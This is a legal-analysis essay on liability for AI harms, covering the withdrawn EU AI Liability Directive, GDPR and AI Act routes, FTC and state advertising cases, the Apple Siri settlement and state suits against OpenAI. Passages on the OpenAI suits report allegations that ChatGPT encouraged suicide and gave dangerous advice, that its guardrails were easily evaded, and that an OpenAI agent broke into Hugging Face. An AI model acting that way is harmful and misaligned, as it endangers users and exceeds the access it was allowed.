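On February 11, 2025, the Commission listed the proposal for withdrawal, citing "no foreseeable agreement". The announcement followed a Paris summit at which US Vice President JD Vance criticised European regulation of AI. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) accepts that American opposition may have influenced the Commission but notes that the proposal was already in trouble. The technology industry had also been pressing for simpler rules, according to IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration*. Voss warned against dropping the proposal, Euronews (2025) reported, and Poland, which then chaired meetings of EU governments, had wanted to keep working on it. The Commission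 approved the withdrawal on July 16 and published the formal notice on October 6 (EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025)).

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, defended withdrawing the directive by arguing that it would have led to fragmented rules across the EU, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025). In 2022 the Commission had argued almost the opposite, that companies and injured people would face 27 different liability regimes without it. Virkkunen had a point, because the proposal left fault and damage to national law and let countries adopt rules more favourable to claimants. But all 27 regimes now remain in place without the few common rules the directive would have added.

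In *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study for Parliament's legal affairs committee, Bertolini (2025) shared this worry but drew a different conclusion, recommending strict liability for high-risk AI, with a single operator responsible to the injured person. The study criticised the withdrawal but judged the original proposal even worse than no legislation, according to MLex's *Strict liability for AI damages called for by EU Parliament study* (2025). Under Bertolini's approach, Faure would not have to find out whether the vendor or the employer had been careless, or which version was to blame. She would still have to prove that the system cost her the job. The approach would do less for people harmed by chatbots outside the high-risk category.

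In *The EU legislative machine pulls back from ePrivacy Reg*, Reed Smith makes the case for doing nothing, expecting ordinary civil liability and the updated product directive to suffice. That may be right for Lena Vogt, the diabetic whom a chatbot told to double her insulin, because she suffered a physical injury, but it is much less convincing for Faure, who lost only income.

### What claimants can use now

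National fault rules differ widely. In France, a person can in principle recover any loss that someone's fault has caused. German negligence law protects health, property and similar rights but generally not income alone, unless the defendant broke a law meant to protect people like the claimant. Courts have not yet settled whether the AI Act's duties count as such laws.

Faure would do better to start with the employer. If its software disadvantaged women, for example because they take more career breaks, she could present facts that suggest discrimination, and the employer would then have to disprove it under EU equality law. In *Meister* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant has no right to learn whether the employer hired someone else, but that a refusal to give any information can count as evidence of discrimination.

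Data protection law can cover some decisions that recital 15 would have excluded. The GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, and in *SCHUFA* (2023) the Court of Justice treated a credit score as such a decision when a lender relied heavily on it. Faure could use the same reasoning even if a recruiter had looked at her score. She can also ask for an explanation of how the software used her data, and claim compensation if a breach of the GDPR harmed her. The company that decides how to use the data must then prove that it was not responsible. That company is usually the employer, so the vendor that wrote and replaced the software may avoid the claim.

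The Digital Services Act does not help her, because it regulates services such as social networks and search engines. It lets users of those services claim compensation when a provider breaks its duties under the Act. The Act could cover an AI feature built into a large search engine, but someone the feature defames may not be one of its users.

### Duties that do not yet apply

A breach of the AI Act would be useful evidence of fault, but the EU has postponed many of the relevant duties. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved their start date for systems in areas such as employment and credit from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027. The duties for high-risk AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, now start on August 2, 2028. When the software rejected Faure in January 2027, the vendor therefore had no AI Act duty to use suitable training data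 or keep logs. She could argue that a careful vendor would already have been meeting the published requirements. The vendor could reply that the EU delayed them because the technical standards were not ready.

The delay lasts longer for older products. A high-risk system already on the market before December 2, 2027, comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly on or after that date. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that this also applies to further copies of the same model. Constant updating puts vendors at a disadvantage because a major update triggers all the Act's duties. This gives them another reason to describe their updates as small. A vendor could also hold back a real improvement to stay outside the Act, and a claimant would then have to argue that this was careless under national law.

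Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions based on high-risk systems, and the EU did not postpone it. But the rules that define which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027, according to the amended dates in Holistic AI's *Article 113*. An employer could argue that the right covers no decisions until then.

The Act's bans, by contrast, have no exemption for older systems. Since December 2, 2026, one ban has covered AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. It applies to a general image tool if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the vendor lacks reasonable safeguards. A vendor that still controls its system may also have to monitor and correct misuse. The ban leaves compensation to national law, but a person whose image a chatbot sexualises today can cite the ban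 as the duty the vendor breached. The women whose pictures Grok altered around the start of 2026 cannot, because the ban did not yet apply.

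## Consumer protection actions over what vendors say about their AI

A regulator who sues an AI vendor over its advertising mainly needs the advertisement, which is dated and doesn't change, and whatever evidence the vendor had for it. Someone who sues over a chatbot's answer may instead have to reconstruct a version of the chatbot that no longer exists. US regulators have brought cases over advertising against several AI companies, and nine states did so against OpenAI in 2026.

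### What makes a claim misleading

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, set out its test for deception in a 1983 policy statement. The agency has to show three things:

1. The company made a representation, left something out or did something that was likely to mislead.
2. It would mislead consumers who were acting reasonably in the circumstances. If the company was addressing a particular group, such as children, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it.
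3. The point was material, meaning that it was likely to affect what people bought or did.

A company also needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before it makes the claim.

Suppose a vendor advertises that its chatbot checks every dose against a medical reference, but the chatbot does not. The advertisement is deceptive on the day it appears, even if no user takes a wrong dose. The FTC does not have to decide whether the chatbot is a product or a service, because Section 5 covers both. The agency also does not have to prove that any version was defective or that the vendor knew the claim was false. The vendor could not use Section 230 as a defense, because it wrote the advertisement itself.

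The test works badly against vague praise such as "the smartest assistant you'll ever meet", which courts do not treat as a factual claim because nobody could check it. A vendor is easier to sue over a published number than over praise of this kind.

### Advertised accuracy

DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged in September 2024 that the company had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer, and had not retained any lawyers to check its legal features. The final order, which all five commissioners approved in January 2025, required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. DoNotPay may not advertise that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has sufficient evidence. Much of the FTC's case concerned DoNotPay's failure to test its product, so that part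 did not depend on which version a customer had used.

Workado sold a tool that estimates whether a person or an AI wrote a text. It advertised 98 percent accuracy, but independent testing found 53 percent on general-purpose writing, according to the FTC's complaint. Random guessing would score about 50 percent. The FTC alleged that Workado had trained or tuned the model only for academic writing. According to the Federal Register's (2025) summary of the complaint, the FTC also alleged that the accuracy claim was false, misleading or lacked support "at the time the representation was made".

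The final order requires Workado to have competent and reliable evidence for any such claim at the time it makes the claim, and to keep that evidence. The company also had to email eligible customers about the settlement and must send the FTC four annual reports, but the order did not require any payment. Because Workado must have the evidence when it makes a claim, it has little room to argue that constant updating excuses a lack of evidence. It cannot justify a claim by improving the detector later, and if it replaces the model and repeats the claim, it needs evidence that supports the claim at that time.

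Texas brought a similar case under its own deceptive practices law against Pieces Technologies, which sells software that summarises patients' records for hospital staff. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, the company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001 percent and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000, which is the same threshold. The Texas Attorney General's Office said that at least four major Texas hospitals were sending the company patient data in real time. It alleged that the advertised rates were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived the hospitals.

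Pieces settled in September 2024. The company must either disclose clearly what its metrics mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them, and the agreement ends automatically after five years (Singer, Hutnik and colleagues, 2024, *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*). HIPAA Journal reports that the agreement includes no financial penalty and that Pieces disputes the attorney general's account.

### When an update overtakes the evidence

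The figure that Pieces advertised shows how much evidence a precise claim can require. If a fraction $p$ of outputs contain a severe error, the chance of finding none in $n$ randomly chosen outputs is $(1-p)^n$. A tester who wants to be 95 percent confident that the rate is below $p$, and who finds no errors at all, therefore needs

$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

Supporting a claim of fewer than 1 error in 100,000 outputs would take about 300,000 error-free outputs. At two minutes each, a clinician would need 10,000 hours to check them, or about five years of full-time work. A claim of fewer than 1 error in 100 would take only about 300 error-free outputs.

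Suppose the vendor finishes the larger test in January and updates the model in March. The January result describes a version the vendor no longer sells, so a claim based on it can become misleading even if no one edits it. If the old figure stays on the vendor's website, the vendor is still making the claim to everyone who reads the page, and it needs a reason to think the claim is true of the March version.

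Repeating a large test after every small change may be impractical, and vendors probably don't have to do it, because the law requires a reasonable basis for their claims rather than certainty. If an update changed only the layout of a product's summaries, a much smaller check might be enough. If it replaced the model, the vendor would have trouble explaining why it expected the error rate to stay the same. The vendor could also date the claim and name the version it tested, but even an accurate dated claim may mislead buyers if the vendor uses it to sell a later version.

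Frequent updating therefore makes precise advertising more expensive rather than freeing vendors from responsibility for it. Vendors will probably publish fewer numbers, which would protect them from cases like Workado's but leave hospitals with less information about what they are buying.

### Selling a phone on a promised update

Apple's advertising raised the question of whether a company can sell a product by advertising an update it has not finished. In summer 2024, Apple began promoting Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features that would include a much improved version of its assistant, Siri. One advertisement showed the actor Bella Ramsey using the new Siri. In March 2025, Apple told customers that the Siri features would be delayed, and buyers started suing that month.

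*Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Approval* (Clarkson, King and colleagues, 2026) gives the buyers' account of the suits. Their combined complaint had 69 plaintiffs and alleged that Apple had shown a feature as working when it did not exist. The complaint also cited a finding by the National Advertising Division, a self-regulatory body of the advertising industry, that Apple's phrase "available now" implied that the new Siri was available at launch.

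Apple answered that it had said from the start that the features would arrive over time, that it had already delivered more than 20 of them, and that people buy iPhones for many reasons. The timing argument is reasonable, because a buyer who reads "coming next year" has not been misled about what the phone does today. It is much weaker against an advertisement that shows the feature working. Loeb & Loeb's *When AI Marketing Gets Ahead of AI Engineering* (2026) calls the dispute "a case about timing" and notes that many makers of connected devices add AI features after launch, as Apple planned to.

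Apple also argued that the buyers would have no damages left once it delivered the features. *Waller v. Hewlett-Packard* (2013) gives this argument some support. In that case, a federal court in California refused to let buyers sue as a class because, after a software update, they "now have just what they paid for".

The buyers' experts provided a way to measure the loss that argument leaves out. They surveyed consumers and estimated that the promise of an AI-enhanced Siri added 5.5 percent to the price of a phone, or about $61 at the average price of $1,110. If a buyer keeps her phone for four years and the features arrive after two, she has paid for four years of the new Siri and received two, so the update reduces her loss to roughly $30. If she sells the phone before the update arrives, she loses the full $61.

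The experts' figure came to a maximum of $2.26 billion across some 37 million phones. Apple agreed to pay $250 million, or about 11 percent of that. Each claimant is due $25 per phone, but the amount may fall, or rise to as much as $95, depending on how many people claim. If the court grants the lawyers the full $70 million in fees they plan to request, about $174 million will remain after fees and other costs. That would be enough to pay $25 each for about 19 percent of the phones, or less than $5 per phone if every owner claimed.

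Buyers can file claims until December 21, 2026, according to *Apple Intelligence Settlement* (Levine, 2026). Judge Noël Wise gave the settlement preliminary approval in July, rejecting an objection that some buyers' claims were worth much more than others'. It has not yet received final approval. *Order Granting Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) expressly makes no finding that Apple broke the law, which leaves open how far a company may go in advertising a future update. The settlement does not cover two suits by Apple shareholders over the same delays.

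### Reliability in the headline and errors in the small print

Warnings helped OpenAI defeat Mark Walters's defamation suit, but they protect companies less in advertising law, where courts consider the overall impression a company created. In *FTC v. Cyberspace.com* (2006), companies had mailed people small checks, usually for $3.50. Anyone who deposited one agreed to pay for internet service, a term disclosed in fine print on the back. The Ninth Circuit held that the mailing was deceptive even though the fine print was accurate.

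A general disclaimer would have helped Workado even less. Buyers of a detector advertised as 98 percent accurate already expect it to be wrong about twice in every 100 texts, so a notice that "results may contain errors" would not have warned them that it was allegedly wrong 47 times. A useful qualification would have had to limit the claim itself, for instance to "98 percent accurate on academic essays", if Workado had evidence for that. Similarly, a vendor can advertise that its chatbot is good at summarising contracts and warn beside the claim that it should not be used for medical advice, but it can't advertise reliable medical advice and then disclaim it in the terms of use.

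A large grey area lies between these cases. If a vendor calls its chatbot "reliable" and places "can make mistakes" under every answer, a court could find that reasonable users understand both, since people call cars reliable even though cars break down. The notice is also much more visible than print on the back of a check. It helps the vendor most with ordinary errors, such as a wrong date. Parents who read it would not learn that the chatbot might encourage a child to hurt himself.

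In June 2025, Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, opened an investigation into the Chinese AI company DeepSeek for allegedly failing to warn users clearly and immediately that its chatbot might invent information. Under EU law on unfair commercial practices, a business can mislead by leaving out information that an average consumer needs for an informed decision, or by presenting it unclearly or too late. The authority closed the case after DeepSeek made binding commitments to improve its warnings, without deciding whether the company had broken the law.

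A vendor in the EU may therefore have to warn users that its AI may produce false outputs, although the warning gives the vendor little protection under the 2024 Product Liability Directive or the GDPR.

### The states' suits against OpenAI

The states' cases concern safety, which is harder to measure than the accuracy of an AI detector. Florida sued first, on June 1, 2026, naming OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, the state has asked the court to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe and from collecting minors' data without notice and parental consent. It also wants a ruling that marketing and distributing ChatGPT in Florida is a public nuisance. The suit has ten counts and seeks penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over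 ChatGPT public safety risks*.

On October 14, eight more states sued OpenAI in their own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. The states coordinated the suits and use the same outside lawyers, and the complaints share long passages, according to Bernard and Hendrix. The suits rest mainly on the states' consumer protection laws, but some add other claims, such as Montana's under its privacy law.

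The states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. They say ChatGPT encouraged suicide, violence and delusions and gave dangerous medical advice and bad tax advice, and that OpenAI called it "trustworthy and reliable" without justification. According to the complaints, OpenAI created a false appearance of safety by giving its app age ratings of 12+ and 13+, relying on guardrails that users could easily get around, and promising to devote more of its computing power to safety research, a promise it did not keep.

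The complaints also cover AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. They cite OpenAI's admissions about a July 2026 incident in which one of its models or agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Iowa brings a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. The headline of Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) refers to this part of the case.

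The eight states suing OpenAI want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). Arizona's Kris Mayes is the only Democrat among the eight attorneys general. Her office's announcement, *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*, emphasizes deception in its title.

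OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack. It acknowledged that "no system can be perfect" and promised to keep adding safeguards, Newsroom America reported. It also objected to rules aimed at "just one company" instead of the whole industry. No court appears to have ruled on the states' claims yet.

Some of these claims look much stronger than others. OpenAI can argue that "trustworthy" is ordinary praise that nobody can test. An age rating is more specific, because a parent may well take "12+" to mean someone has judged the app suitable for a 12-year-old. The promise about computing power is also specific, but the states would have to show that it affected anyone's decision to use ChatGPT.

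The suits cover several years and many versions of ChatGPT, and OpenAI may object that a failure in one version does not make a statement about another version false. The states can answer by judging each statement against how ChatGPT behaved and what evidence OpenAI had when the statement was made. If OpenAI told parents in March 2025 that ChatGPT was safe for teenagers, the protections for teenagers that it added in August 2026 do not bear on that statement, although they may make a similar one true today. To show how ChatGPT treated vulnerable users at the time, the states will need some of the same records as the families suing OpenAI in California. Consumer protection law does not require the states to prove that a particular version caused a particular death, but they must still prove that "safe" was misleading.

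OpenAI's knowledge may also affect the size of any penalty. Florida's civil penalty of up to $10,000 applies to wilful violations, which the statute defines to include conduct that a company should have known was deceptive. A state could use OpenAI's early internal discussions of sycophancy, or the whistleblowers' warnings cited in the complaints, as evidence of wilfulness without showing that anyone at OpenAI had read a particular conversation.

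### The FTC's change of course

The FTC's position has shifted with the administration. In December 2024 it approved an order against Rytr, whose AI tool wrote consumer reviews for subscribers. Two commissioners dissented, including Andrew Ferguson, who became chairman the following month. In July 2025 the White House, in its AI Action Plan, told the agency to review its orders and set aside any that unduly burdened AI innovation. The FTC set aside the Rytr order on December 22, 2025, its first step under the plan, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*.

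The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* gives legal as well as political reasons. The original complaint accused Rytr of giving others the means to deceive. Some subscribers had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews, but the complaint did not allege that anyone published a false one, or that Rytr knew or should have known of such use. The complaint also called the service "unfair", which requires a substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. The commission found that it had not adequately alleged any injury. Ferguson had argued that the same theory would condemn makers of pencils and printers.

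That criticism of the Rytr case is reasonable, but it does not apply to DoNotPay or Workado, which made claims about their own products. The order itself endorses action against companies that deceive consumers about what their AI can do, and cites DoNotPay as an example. The commission approved the final Workado order under Ferguson. The reversal therefore narrowed the FTC's authority over what users do with AI tools but did not change the rule on vendors' own claims.

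In 2026 the FTC turned to the largest vendors. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations, in an investigation that began that summer. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and disclosed that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic has warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to its models' design.

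A subpoena demands evidence without accusing anyone of breaking the law, but this investigation could reach further than the earlier cases. If a vendor tells the public that it tests every model thoroughly before release, the FTC can compare that statement with the tests the vendor ran on each version. Such a statement is risky for a vendor that updates every few weeks unless its testing keeps up.

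State enforcement has depended less on Washington. Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* described Kentucky's suit against Character.AI as a template other states could adapt, and reported that 36 attorneys general had written to Congress opposing a moratorium on state AI laws. Virginia and Oregon have since sued over Grok's sexualised images. But attorneys general are also politicians, and most are elected. Seven of the eight who sued OpenAI in October are Republicans, and a successor could settle cheaply or drop a case.

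### What injured people get from these actions

The penalties so far have been small. DoNotPay paid $193,000, and neither Workado nor Pieces paid anything. One reason is that the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim. It can seek civil penalties once the company breaks an order, so the first case often serves as a warning. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court also removed the agency's main way of recovering consumers' money directly through a federal court.

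States have more power to impose penalties. For example, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety shortly before the October suits (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Penalties per violation add up quickly when a product has millions of users. If a Florida court counted each of 20,000 misled parents as a violation, the maximum penalty would be $200 million, although OpenAI would certainly dispute that way of counting.

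The orders also mostly govern a company's future claims, so a quick repair can help. In *FTC v. Shire ViroPharma* (2019), the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit held that the agency could not use its usual route to a federal court order against conduct that had ended, unless the company was violating the law or about to do so. A vendor that has withdrawn a false claim could use this ruling to resist such an order. The FTC could still bring a case in its own administrative proceedings, and a state could still seek penalties for the period when the claim was public.

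Very little of the money reaches people who have been seriously hurt. The usual measure of loss is what a customer overpaid, as in Apple's case, and for a free chatbot that may be nothing. California's unfair competition law, which Adam Raine's parents have included in their suit, lets private plaintiffs obtain a court order and recover money the defendant took from them, but not damages for a death. Ellen Marsh, the bookkeeper whom a chatbot falsely calls an embezzler, has even less to gain because she bought nothing and relied on no advertisement. If the FTC stopped the vendor from advertising its answers about people as accurate, her clients might become more sceptical of them, but she would receive no compensation.

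These actions may help injured people most by preserving evidence. A coalition led by New York and California is investigating OpenAI, and New York has subpoenaed documents on its advertising, its efforts to keep users engaged and its internal policies for its models, according to ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI's impact on children and vulnerable users*. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reported that OpenAI is cooperating. In August, after the Hugging Face incident, 15 State attorneys general (2026) wrote to OpenAI asking it to preserve all potentially relevant documents and data.

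A vendor may have replaced the version involved by the time it receives a letter from an injured person's lawyer, but attorneys general can act on a pattern of complaints before any one victim is ready to sue. Private plaintiffs do not automatically see what a state collects, and a settlement may keep much of it secret, but if the vendor was required to keep the records, a court can later order it to produce them.
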